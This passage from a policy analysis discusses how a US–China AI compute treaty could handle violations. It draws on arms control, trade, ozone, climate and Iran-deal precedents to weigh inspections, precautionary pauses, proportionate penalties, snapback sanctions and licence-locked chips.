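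Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the lack of challenge inspections to politics, because states tend not to request them against a violator that a great power protects. A government may also hesitate because it might have to reveal how it learned of a suspicious site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence has gone, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. The accused state can also respond by requesting an inspection itself.

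Governments have found less confrontational ways to use the OPCW. Over the past decade, it has sent special missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom under arrangements made for each case. Members also use the clarification procedure. According to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), France joined a formal request for clarification on 5 March 2026 and sent a further note about it 60 days later, on 4 May. At that point, a member whose concern remains unresolved may ask for a special session of the whole membership.

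Challenge inspections may have deterred some cheating even without being used, though nobody can measure how much. Critics thought the failure to request one in Syria did real harm. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection after the chemical attack at Douma in April 2018, instead of launching air strikes a week later.

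The inspectorate also depends on information that many members have not provided. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter the country, and 107 had not provided radio frequencies for the team to use. Another 20 had given no usable information about visas. The convention's 108 hours begin when the team reaches the point of entry, so these gaps could cause delays before that period starts. Visas, flight clearances and entry points for AI inspectors should be in place before an AI treaty's limits take effect.

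Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that certain computing anomalies should automatically trigger an inspection, so that inspections don't rely on accusations. No government would have to stake its reputation or reveal an intelligence source, and the inspected party could treat the visit as a technical matter. This would be especially useful between the United States and China, since each is a great power that can protect itself.

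Choosing the trigger is the difficult part, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave it for later work. A sensitive trigger would send inspectors out constantly, and a cheating state could try to stay just below a published threshold. Automatic triggers would also work only where there are meters. If a party were suspected of having an undeclared data centre, some government would still have to accuse it.

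### The Standing Consultative Commission

Before anyone demands an inspection, experts from both sides can discuss the evidence in private. The main precedent is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Their delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The commission could not vote or rule on a violation, so it could settle an issue only if both governments agreed.

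During the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union often settled concerns about compliance by raising them with each other. In 1973, American satellites spotted new silos at Soviet missile fields, although the two countries had agreed to stop building launchers. The Soviet delegation said the silos were for launch control crews, and the United States accepted this by 1977, after watching the silos for several years. The American delegation also complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be using an air-defence radar in missile tests, and the activity stopped within weeks. Moscow complained that the large shelters American crews had put over missile silos during construction work were a form of concealment, and the United States eventually cut the size of the shelters by about half.

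In 1976, the Soviet delegation acknowledged that its military was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers. Moscow promised to finish by 1 June and agreed not to begin sea trials of any more submarines carrying replacement missiles until it had finished. This small precautionary pause kept the Soviet Union from gaining anything by its delay, and it ended when the dismantling was complete.

Baker and colleagues quote Allan Krass, an arms control specialist, who wrote in 1985 that a commission of this kind was perhaps the most important form of cooperation between parties. He thought its purpose should be "entirely on the side of preserving agreements". By then the commission had spent two years on a dispute it could not resolve.

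### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty restricted where each country could build radars that warn of missile attack. New ones had to be on the edge of its territory and face outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide a missile defence. In mid-1983, an American satellite photographed an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

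The United States raised the matter in the commission that autumn. The Soviet delegation replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. American analysts found this implausible because the building closely resembled known early-warning radars and faced a poor direction for tracking satellites. The two sides agreed on where the radar was but not on its purpose, which was hard to prove before anyone had switched it on.

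The Reagan administration then made its accusation public in a January 1984 report to Congress, which called Soviet nuclear tests a likely violation and the radar "almost certainly" one. A year later, the administration dropped the words "almost certainly". In October 1985, Moscow offered to stop building the radar if the United States gave up modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain. Washington refused to give up work that it considered legal in exchange for an end to a violation.

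In September 1987, the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress walk through the site and take photographs. They found a poorly built structure that was years from completion and seemed badly suited to directing a missile defence. The following month, Moscow announced a one-year halt to construction. At a review of the treaty in August 1988, the United States still warned that it might declare a material breach. It also said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research.

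In September 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar openly violated the treaty, and said the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth about it. According to later Russian accounts, military planners knew the location was illegal but chose it because building in the far north, where the treaty would have allowed a radar, was more expensive.

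The Soviet Union admitted the violation six years after the accusation, more because of Gorbachev's change of policy than because of anything the experts said in Geneva. Still, the dispute showed that a limited response can preserve a treaty through a deliberate violation, since the United States remained in the ABM Treaty until 2002. The United States could wait because the radar never operated, whereas a state that secretly trained a model could be using it long before six years had passed.

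Judging by the commission's record, private talks work best when one side has misread what it saw, or when a party can easily correct its behaviour without admitting a violation. A delegation can quietly arrange for an activity to stop, whereas a government that faces a public charge has to defend itself. Private talks are much less useful when a government has decided to break the rules, and its delegates may not know this. A Chinese or American engineer on an AI commission might sincerely deny the existence of a military project that his government had hidden from him.

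Secrecy also makes it easy to stall, and two sessions a year would be far too few for AI. The parties would need experts permanently on call, with access to the meter records and authority to arrange a joint test. The parties should also have to report after a few days whether they have resolved the question, even if the details remain private.

### Who pays for a pause

Baker and colleagues describe the pause as a response to extreme cases and say little about how it would end. A useful pause would preserve the evidence as well as stop the work. Cutting the power would erase whatever was in the chips' memory. An operator could instead save the state of the job, as developers do regularly during training in case of hardware faults, and let inspectors seal the copy. An innocent developer could then resume almost where it stopped.

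A pause can also leave part of a data centre running. Large training runs need fast links between thousands of chips, while a finished model can often answer queries using only a few. Cutting those links in the suspect hall might therefore stop a large run without interrupting service to a hospital or bank. This would not stop small-scale violations, but they are rarely urgent enough to justify a pause.

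The operator and its customers bear most of the cost of a pause. The three-day halt of 10,000 chips in the earlier example costs about $1.4 million. At the same rate, a national shutdown of a million chips for a month would cost about $1.4 billion, not counting lost business. The government that requests the pause pays nothing and may gain from its competitor's delay.

One remedy would be to make the requesting state pause the same number of its own chips. That would remove the competitive gain, but it would be a heavier burden on the state with fewer chips. It would also double the number of chips paused when a request is justified.

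Compensation is simpler. If three in four requests were mistaken, as in the earlier example, a state that paid for each mistaken three-day pause would pay an average of about $1.1 million per request. A major power could easily afford that when it was seriously worried, but it would think harder before asking for a national shutdown.

There are two objections to paying compensation. A state that already hesitates to accuse its rival might hesitate more if it might also have to pay, and a guilty party that hid its evidence well would receive money. The parties could meet the first objection by paying ordinary claims from a fund to which both contribute, and charging the requesting state only if it had abused its right. Under a similar rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the convention's council must consider after each challenge inspection whether the requesting state abused its right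 and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost. To address the second objection, the fund could refuse to pay any party that admitted inspectors late or withheld its logs.

Compensation cannot restore lost time, however, so a pause also needs a firm time limit. If a pause lasted until the verifier was satisfied, the verifier would have control over its rival's industry, and the pause would become a penalty without any finding of guilt. The first pause could end automatically after three days, unless the investigation had produced new evidence to support an extension. Three days would be too short under the chemical convention's 108-hour limit for letting inspectors in, since the chips could restart before they had entered the building. Under the MIRI draft's 24-hour limit, inspectors would have two days inside. If the inspected party kept them out, the three days should not begin until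 it let them in.

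## Penalties in proportion to the violation

A precautionary pause ends when its time limit runs out or the investigation ends. If the investigation confirms a violation, the parties have to decide what the violator should lose. Most governments would agree that the loss should be in proportion to the violation, but they may mean different things by proportion.

### Four aims and four measures

Suppose a company secretly trains a model with ten times the compute the MIRI draft allows, using 10,000 H100 chips for about a month. Its government discovers the run, reports it and lets inspectors in. The other party could have four different aims in responding.

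One aim of a penalty is to restore compliance. For that aim, the pressure should be just enough to make complying more attractive than continuing the violation, and it should stop when the party complies. Since the government has already admitted inspectors, it may need very little pressure.

If the penalty is meant to undo the gain, its size depends on what the violator obtained. The company would have to delete the model. It also exceeded the cap by 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it might have to leave the same chips idle for 26 days, which is how long they took to do the excess computation.

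Deterrence requires a larger penalty, because inspectors will miss some violations. With the 60% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate used earlier, the penalty would have to be about 1.8 times the gain, or 47 idle days.

The other party may also want to protect itself, in which case the response should be proportionate to the danger that remains. If copies of a dangerous model may survive, the parties might need years of searches and monitoring.

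How long a response should last also depends on its aim. Pressure to restore compliance ends when the violator complies, but a deterrent penalty has to continue after that, or a party could cheat until it was caught and then avoid any penalty by stopping. A government that calls its response "proportionate" should therefore specify the aim. Otherwise the violator may mistake protective monitoring for punishment and object that it lasts far too long.

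### What the law of countermeasures allows

If a treaty has no penalties of its own, an injured state can take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that international law permits as a way to make the violating state comply again. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility do not allow countermeasures as punishment. Unlike termination for material breach, a countermeasure leaves the treaty in force.

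The injured state must first call on the violator to comply, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It may suspend its own obligations only temporarily, and as far as possible in a way that lets it resume them. It must end its countermeasures once the violator has met its obligations, and suspend them if the violation has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states, unless the violator obstructs the proceedings. Countermeasures may never involve force or breach fundamental human rights.

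Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the violation and the rights at stake. The law therefore starts from the victim's loss rather than the violator's gain, and the two can differ greatly. For example, a secret training run might bring a developer a modest commercial benefit while badly frightening a rival government.

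In 1978, France refused to let the airline Pan Am transfer Paris-bound passengers to a smaller plane in London, and French police surrounded one of the planes. The United States moved to stop Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles. A tribunal found that the US response was not clearly disproportionate. It considered the principle in dispute as well as the airlines' losses, and admitted that such comparisons can only be approximate. Dunworth cites the case as confirming the right to take countermeasures.

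A state can also respond unlawfully to a real violation. In 1989, Hungary stopped work on its part of a joint dam project on the Danube. Czechoslovakia then built a substitute on its own territory that diverted most of the river. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

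Under an AI treaty, a state could lawfully stop sending data to a party that had stopped sending its own. It would be much harder to justify exceeding the training cap because a rival had done so, since the training run would be irreversible and would endanger every other party as well as the violator. But the response need not involve the duty that the violator broke, so a state could suspend a trade commitment instead.

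Dunworth doubts that countermeasures are always available under arms control treaties. A ban on using a weapon may count as a humanitarian rule, which states must not break in reprisal. A rule against releasing models that help people make pathogens might closely resemble such a ban, though a training cap does not. She adds that countermeasures are politically difficult without credible confirmation of the violation, because the injured state is acting on its own judgment. Negotiators can avoid some of these problems by writing penalties into the treaty, as they have in trade, ozone and climate agreements.

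### Trade penalties equal to the harm

Under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a state that wins a case can retaliate if the loser does not comply by a deadline. It can raise tariffs on the loser's goods, but only enough to match the harm it is suffering. If the two states disagree about the amount, arbitrators set it.

In 1998 the European Union lost a WTO case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and it had not lifted the ban by the May 1999 deadline. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year. The arbitrators estimated how much beef American producers would have sold in Europe without the ban, subtracted what they were actually selling, and allowed $116.8 million. The United States then imposed 100% duties on European products including Roquefort cheese and truffles.

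The European Union kept the ban anyway. In 2009, it agreed to admit more hormone-free beef without duty, and the United States agreed in return to phase out its retaliation. In a dispute over bananas, by contrast, arbitrators allowed retaliation of $191.4 million a year in 1999, and the European Union agreed to change its import rules two years later. A penalty equal to the harm will sometimes restore compliance, but it lets a rich violator pay and continue the violation.

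The WTO also counts harm only from the deadline for compliance, so a violator keeps whatever it gained earlier. In March 2002, the United States imposed tariffs on steel, which the WTO later found unlawful. President George W. Bush lifted them in December 2003, just before European retaliation was due to begin. American steelmakers had been protected for 21 months, and the United States faced no penalty. Since then, the collapse of the WTO's appeals system has made it easier for a losing state to delay. If an AI treaty worked this way, a developer could finish several forbidden training runs before any penalty applied.

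Having arbitrators set the amount is more useful. They cut the American request by 42% in the beef case and by 63% in the banana case, where the United States had asked for $520 million. An accuser shouldn't calculate its own compensation. But beef has a market price, whereas arbitrators would have little basis for valuing a rival's loss of security.

### Ozone and the offer of help

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires states to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1992, its members adopted a list of responses to noncompliance: assistance, cautions, and suspension of rights and privileges under the treaty, such as trade in the chemicals or access to funding. A committee of ten members hears cases and recommends what to do. Several states have referred themselves to the committee.

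Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending production of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols. Its economy had shrunk drastically and its factories could not afford to convert. The treaty's members set conditions, including limits on where Russia could export the chemicals, and supported international funding for the phase-out. Russia objected to the trade limits but cooperated with the programme. It closed its CFC production in December 2000, almost five years late, and soon returned to compliance.

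This procedure aims to restore compliance, so the amount of help depends on what a state needs to comply, not on how much harm it did. It worked for Russia partly because Russia really did lack money and the factories were hard to hide. An AI treaty could take the same approach to a ministry that cannot get its meters to work. But offering money to a government that has deliberately hidden a data centre would reward it for cheating.

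### The Kyoto Protocol and Canada's departure

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrial countries emission limits for 2008 to 2012. If a country exceeded its limit, the rules required it to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would have 130 million tonnes deducted from its next allowance. It would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance and would lose the right to sell emission permits.

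The first 100 million tonnes undo the gain, and the other 30 million are a surcharge to compensate for the delay and deter violations. A penalty of 1.3 times the gain deters cheating only if the chance of catching a violator exceeds the chance of penalising a compliant party by at least 77 percentage points (1 ÷ 1.3). That gap was plausible for Kyoto because countries published their emissions and experts reviewed the figures. With the invented AI rates of 60% and 5%, a party that gained 100 by cheating would increase its expected penalty by only about 72.

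Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011, the government announced that Canada would leave the protocol. It said staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on permits from other countries. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the period ended, and Canada never faced the deduction.

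The countries that remained met their limits, some by buying permits, so the deduction was never tested. Even if Canada had stayed, the penalty would have depended on its accepting a limit for the next period, which Japan and Russia declined to do while staying in the protocol. It was also uncertain whether the penalty was binding, because the protocol required an amendment for binding consequences and its members had adopted the rules by an ordinary decision.

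An AI treaty could provide that penalties for earlier violations still apply after a state withdraws, which would make it harder to leave with the benefits of a violation. A state that has left can still refuse to pay, so a better safeguard would be something valuable that the other parties already hold.

### New START from suspension to expiry

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved. By February 2023, they had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (American Journal of International Law, 2023).

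The two countries agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States ended its part in the pause in June 2022 and gave notice of an inspection that August. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection. It argued that American travel and visa restrictions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. The United States replied that the exemption clause was only for specific difficulties at particular sites. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed compliance, four days before it was due to begin.

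In January 2023, the State Department reported to Congress that Russia had broken two obligations under New START by refusing inspections and failing to hold a required meeting within 45 days of the proposed date. Both violations were procedural, and a spokesperson said Russia could correct them by admitting inspectors and attending a meeting. Instead, President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) points out that the treaty has no provision for suspension.

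Russia, in turn, said the United States had not converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers to non-nuclear use in a way that Russia could confirm. It also complained that Ukraine, with American help, had tried to strike the bases that Americans wanted to inspect. The Russian foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach and argued that the American wish to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which the treaty was signed. The United States replied that it had exhibited the converted equipment, that Russian inspectors had visas and air routes, and that the war did not excuse Russia from the treaty.

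On 28 February, Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States regarded the suspension as invalid, so it treated each omission as a new violation and responded with countermeasures. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four. The United States withheld its own data update on 30 March. From 1 June it also withheld notifications and telemetry (the data that missiles transmit in flight) and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Withholding telemetry was hardly a countermeasure, since the treaty required it only for as many launches as both sides agreed on, and they had agreed on none.

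The United States followed the legal rules closely. It told Russia about the measures in advance, called them proportionate and reversible, and offered to undo them if Russia returned to compliance. It kept to the treaty's limits on weapons and continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989. Because it withheld only what Russia had already withheld, it could easily defend the measures as proportionate.

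The American measures did not restore compliance. In talks just before the June measures, Moscow "refused to change their current course", an American official said in Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Russia resumed neither inspections nor data exchanges in 2024. The Kremlin had said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. It cared far more about the war than about American missile data, so a proportionate response within the treaty was unlikely to change its position.

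The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because the two countries had already used the only extension it allowed, not because of the countermeasures. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says Russia offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no formal answer before the deadline. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

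### Whether withholding data punishes the violator

In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concluded that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit during much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times. The United States had high confidence that there was no large-scale violation, but could no longer determine whether Russia was complying.

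Satellites and other intelligence tools can find missile silos and submarines, but they are much less suited to counting the warheads inside a missile. Under the treaty, American inspectors could choose a missile at a Russian base and count its warheads, up to ten times a year. The U.S. State Department acknowledged that even full inspections would have left some uncertainty.

Russia had already deprived the United States of information in this way before Washington took any countermeasures. The countermeasures then reduced Russia's knowledge of American forces as well, but Russia does not seem to have minded much. It had stopped the exchange first, knowing that the United States might do the same, and had not announced an inspection of its own since February 2020. A party that ends an exchange has usually decided that it can manage without the other side's information, so withholding that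 information is likely to be a weak punishment.

Withholding data as a penalty can also hurt the state that does it. The Federation of American Scientists expects planners in the United States and Russia to rely more on worst-case assumptions now that they have less information, which could lead them to build more weapons. In May 2023 the United States published the overall numbers of its forces, a small part of the data it had withheld in March, so it seems to have seen some value in remaining partly open.

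Continuing to send everything could have let Russia benefit from a treaty it refused to obey. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the measures would help prevent that. Thomas Wright, another former official, thought the overall response was too accommodating. RFE/RL reported that he called the treaty's last years a "zombie extension" and argued that the United States should not simply have kept to the limits.

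A mutual loss of monitoring would be more dangerous under an AI treaty. If China disconnected the meters in its data centres and the United States did the same, the United States would learn nothing more about Chinese training runs, while China would lose its assurance about American ones and have a stronger reason to race. Satellites could show each side the other's buildings but not what the chips were computing.

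The parties could instead withhold the readings without switching off the meters. Each party would keep recording into sealed storage that the other had helped design. If the violator returned to compliance, they could exchange the records and check what had happened in the meantime. The New START measures were not reversible in that sense, because inspectors cannot go back and count the warheads a missile carried in 2024. But sealed records would put little pressure on a violator, so the penalty would have to come from something it valued more.

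### Responses for each grade of AI violation

Scher and colleagues list export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects as responses to violations. Their overview does not match these responses to grades of violation. The table matches them to the grades set out earlier, from minor to grave, and adds responses inferred from other treaties. Responses for lower grades can also be used for higher ones.

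| Grade | Response | Main aim | When it ends | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Technical help with declarations and meters | Restore compliance | When declarations are accurate | Inferred from the ozone treaty |
| Moderate | More sampling and interviews at the site | Protect | After six months without a new discrepancy | Baker and colleagues propose closer checks for inconclusive findings; the time limit is inferred |
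| Moderate | Deletion of the model, and idle chips until they have missed as much computing as the excess | Undo the gain | When the chips have made up the excess | Inferred from Kyoto |
| Serious | Idle chips for twice the excess | Deter | When the chips have made up twice the excess | Inferred from Kyoto, with a higher multiple for imperfect detection |
| Serious | Surrender of the chips used, to storage that both sides guard | Protect and deter | After a fixed term, if no further violation occurs | Inferred |
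| Grave | Limits on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the violator | Protect and deter | When inspectors have accounted for the violator's chips | Scher and colleagues propose the controls; the end point is inferred |
| Grave | Suspension of treaty benefits, such as access to shared AI infrastructure | Restore compliance and deter | When the violator complies and admits inspectors | Scher and colleagues propose the benefits; suspending them is inferred from the ozone treaty |

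A company that exceeded the cap by 3% on a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would have to leave the chips idle for about two hours, which is hardly worth disputing. For the secret run at ten times the cap, a penalty of twice the excess would idle the same cluster for 52 days, at a cost of about $25 million. For a state that trained a model at a hundred times the cap, the same penalty would last almost 19 months and cost about $275 million. A large developer would notice a loss of $25 million but could afford it, and a government that expected a decisive military advantage would give little weight to $275 million. Lost operating time therefore works best as a penalty for moderate violations.

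The heavier penalties also have to be enforced, and Canada's departure suggests that a violator may leave the treaty if they depend on its later cooperation. Each party could instead deposit some chips in a third country before the limits take effect, and lose them if it committed a serious violation. The parties would have to renew the deposits because chips become outdated within a few years. The host country would also be guarding equipment that it might want for itself.

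Export limits affect the two powers unequally. The United States and its allies control much of the equipment needed to make advanced chips, while China dominates the processing of rare earths, which many industries need. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Threatening to cut off what China already cannot buy would deter little, so a treaty might have to relax some of these controls before it could threaten to restore them. American officials might consider that too large a concession, since China could keep the chips it had bought if the agreement later collapsed.

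A state that reports its own company's violation should face a lighter penalty than one that hides it. Otherwise, a government that discovers a secret training run will have reason to keep quiet. The company could still lose its chips, while the state would only have to accept extra monitoring. Rivals might suspect that the government ordered the run and then blamed the company, but the extra monitoring would give them some protection if they were right.

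### When a violation produces knowledge

Suppose a developer runs forbidden experiments and finds a way to train models with a third of the usual computing power. Even if inspectors seize the chips and watch the staff delete every file, the researchers will still remember the method.

Iran's nuclear programme raised the same problem. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the limits and gained experience with better centrifuges. Britain, France and Germany warned in 2021 that Iran could not lose the knowledge it was gaining. By early 2022, American officials reportedly expected that even if the original limits were restored, Iran would need well under a year to produce enough material for a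 bomb.

The AI developer's rivals could ask it to share the method. That would remove its advantage over them, but it would also help everyone reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which the treaty exists to prevent. Waiting for the advantage to disappear might not work either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a threefold improvement is worth about a year of normal progress, but if the treaty also restricts research into algorithms, compliant rivals may take much longer than a year to find the method.

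The parties could instead try to restore the breakout time. With the new method, a cluster of 10,000 chips could train a model as capable as the cap allows in about one day, instead of about three. If the treaty then let the violator connect only a third as many chips at any site, training would again take about three days. This limit would protect the other parties even though the violator still knew the method, and it could end once they no longer considered the method dangerous. It would not help against an undeclared site, where the violator could connect as many chips as it liked.

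The parties would also have to measure the improvement itself, since a penalty based on the FLOP used in the experiments could be trivial. A computer that both sides trusted could train small models with the old and new methods and release only the ratio between them. The violator might submit a weakened version of its method, and gains on small models don't always carry over to large ones. If the violator's later declared models performed better than the ratio implied, inspectors would have grounds to repeat the test.

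## Automatic sanctions and the use of force

A government considering a grave violation will ask whether its rivals would impose the penalty. Those rivals may hesitate because export limits hurt the exporter too, and the violator or one of its allies may sit on the body that has to approve the penalty. Negotiators can make the threat more believable by having the penalty take effect unless somebody acts to stop it. If penalties fail, the remaining options are to disable or attack the violator's chips, or to leave the treaty.

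### How sanctions on Iran could return

In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other participants were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran could open a dispute about any of them, and any of them could open one about Iran, without another participant's signature or a finding by the IAEA. If the dispute stayed unresolved, UN sanctions could "snap back". The table gives the fastest timetable.

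| Day | Step | What could slow or end it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A participant complains to the Joint Commission, on which all of them sit | |
| 0–15 | The Commission tries to resolve the complaint | An extension by consensus |
| 15–30 | Foreign ministers, a three-member Advisory Board, or both consider it | An extension of the ministers' time by consensus |
| 30–35 | The Commission considers the Board's opinion | A solution that satisfies the complainant |
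| 35 | The complainant may notify the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance" | The complainant's own decision not to |
| 45 | If no Council member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president must propose one | |
| By 65 | The Council votes | Adoption of the resolution, or word from the complainant that the issue is resolved |
| 65 | At midnight Greenwich time, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again | |

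Each side of the dispute appointed one member of the Advisory Board, and the third was independent. Either the accuser or the accused could ask for the Board's opinion, which was non-binding. An accuser could therefore still go to the Security Council even if the Board disagreed with it, and the Council had promised only to take the opinion into account.

The UN Security Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. Either Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran by itself. Under Resolution 2231, which the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces in full, the Council would instead vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto could only help bring them back.

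The resolution also protected companies that had relied on the deal, since restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed. If nobody had used snapback by 18 October 2025, the power to do so would lapse and the Council would close Iran's case.

### Snapback from 2020 to 2026

Britain, France and Germany first opened a dispute on 14 January 2020, after Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. Iran replied that it was reacting to the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* found that the text appeared to favour the Europeans, because a party had to go through the formal process before it stopped complying. The first stage should have taken 15 days, but on 4 February the participants extended it indefinitely.

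That August, the United States tried to trigger snapback. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members refused to recognise the attempt, mostly because the United States was no longer a participant. The Trump administration announced that the sanctions were back, and almost every other government ignored the announcement.

By 2025, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the deal's limit, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%. The three European governments offered to delay snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They notified the Council on 28 August, seven weeks before the snapback power lapsed.

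Russia and China said the notification was void. Russia argued that the Joint Commission had never decided to activate the dispute process, and Iran argued that nobody had completed it. They also said the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and so could not invoke it. The Europeans replied that the deal's coordinator had confirmed the start of the dispute in January 2020 and that Iran's violations met the resolution's conditions.

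Russia's point about the Commission is weak, because the deal let any single participant refer a complaint. The objection that the process was unfinished is stronger, since the participants left the first stage open for more than five years. But for snapback, the resolution requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance. The argument about the Europeans' own conduct has some support in general international law, though the resolution does not make snapback depend on that conduct.

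On 19 September, only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. The 30 days ran out on 27 September, and the UN Secretariat told member states that the old resolutions applied again. China, Iran and Russia rejected this, and on 18 October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired.

The two camps have disagreed ever since about which law is in force. At a meeting on 10 July 2026, Russia and China objected to discussing Iran at all, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. They lost the vote 11 to 2 and could not block the discussion, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. In September, the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council again, according to Al-Ahed, a Lebanese outlet relaying Iran's state news agency. The Council met to discuss the referral on 27 October, again over Russian and Chinese opposition.

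The veto did matter on 17 September, when Russia and China blocked the renewal of the panel of experts that tracks breaches of the sanctions, although 11 members supported it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every country, but acknowledges in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* that the panel will no longer operate. The United States wants a separate panel outside the Council. Its ambassador accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The experts would have investigated transfers like these.

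### What an automatic return gains and loses

Snapback worked as intended. Three governments used it to restore UN sanctions on schedule over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council, who could have vetoed an ordinary resolution. A threat of sanctions is more believable when carrying it out requires no further agreement.

But the sanctions still depend on governments to apply them, and Russia and China say there are none to apply. The automatic rule covered the old resolutions but not the renewal of the experts' mandate. Under an AI treaty, the inspectors' mandate and budget should continue by default too. Otherwise, a violator's ally could leave the penalties in place but stop anyone from checking whether they are enforced.

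A believable threat did not keep Iran within the limits either. American sanctions had already cut much of its trade by 2019, so there was less left for the UN sanctions to cut. Once the UN sanctions returned, the Europeans had also used up their main source of pressure.

The design was also inflexible, because a small violation would have brought back the same six resolutions as a large one. The Europeans would lose the power to trigger snapback in autumn 2025, which pushed them to act before then, whatever the state of the talks. Undoing snapback now takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The accuser also decided for itself whether the violation was significant. That power is safer in a deal where only one side is inspected than between two rivals who inspect each other.

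The United States and China could set up an automatic penalty without the Security Council. Each could relax some export limits when the treaty began, and the limits could return a fixed number of days after a complaint unless both governments agreed otherwise. Neither government would then have to decide to punish its rival during a crisis. But a government could also trigger the penalty over a false alarm, or because it regretted relaxing the limits. It would be safer to start the countdown only after a formal finding of a grave violation, and to restore the limits in stages.

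Even an automatic penalty could come too late to interrupt a training run. The Iranian timetable needs 65 days, while a run at a hundred times the MIRI draft's cap would take about a month on 100,000 H100 chips. A penalty on that schedule could still deter a run or punish it afterwards.

### Chips that stop without approval

A penalty built into the chips could take effect much faster. In one basic design, a chip runs until it receives an order to stop, which a violator could evade by disconnecting the chip from the network. In the other, the chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, a digitally signed permission that expires. A security processor on the chip checks the signature and blocks further work when the licence runs out. Disconnecting this chip doesn't help the violator, because it can't receive a new licence.

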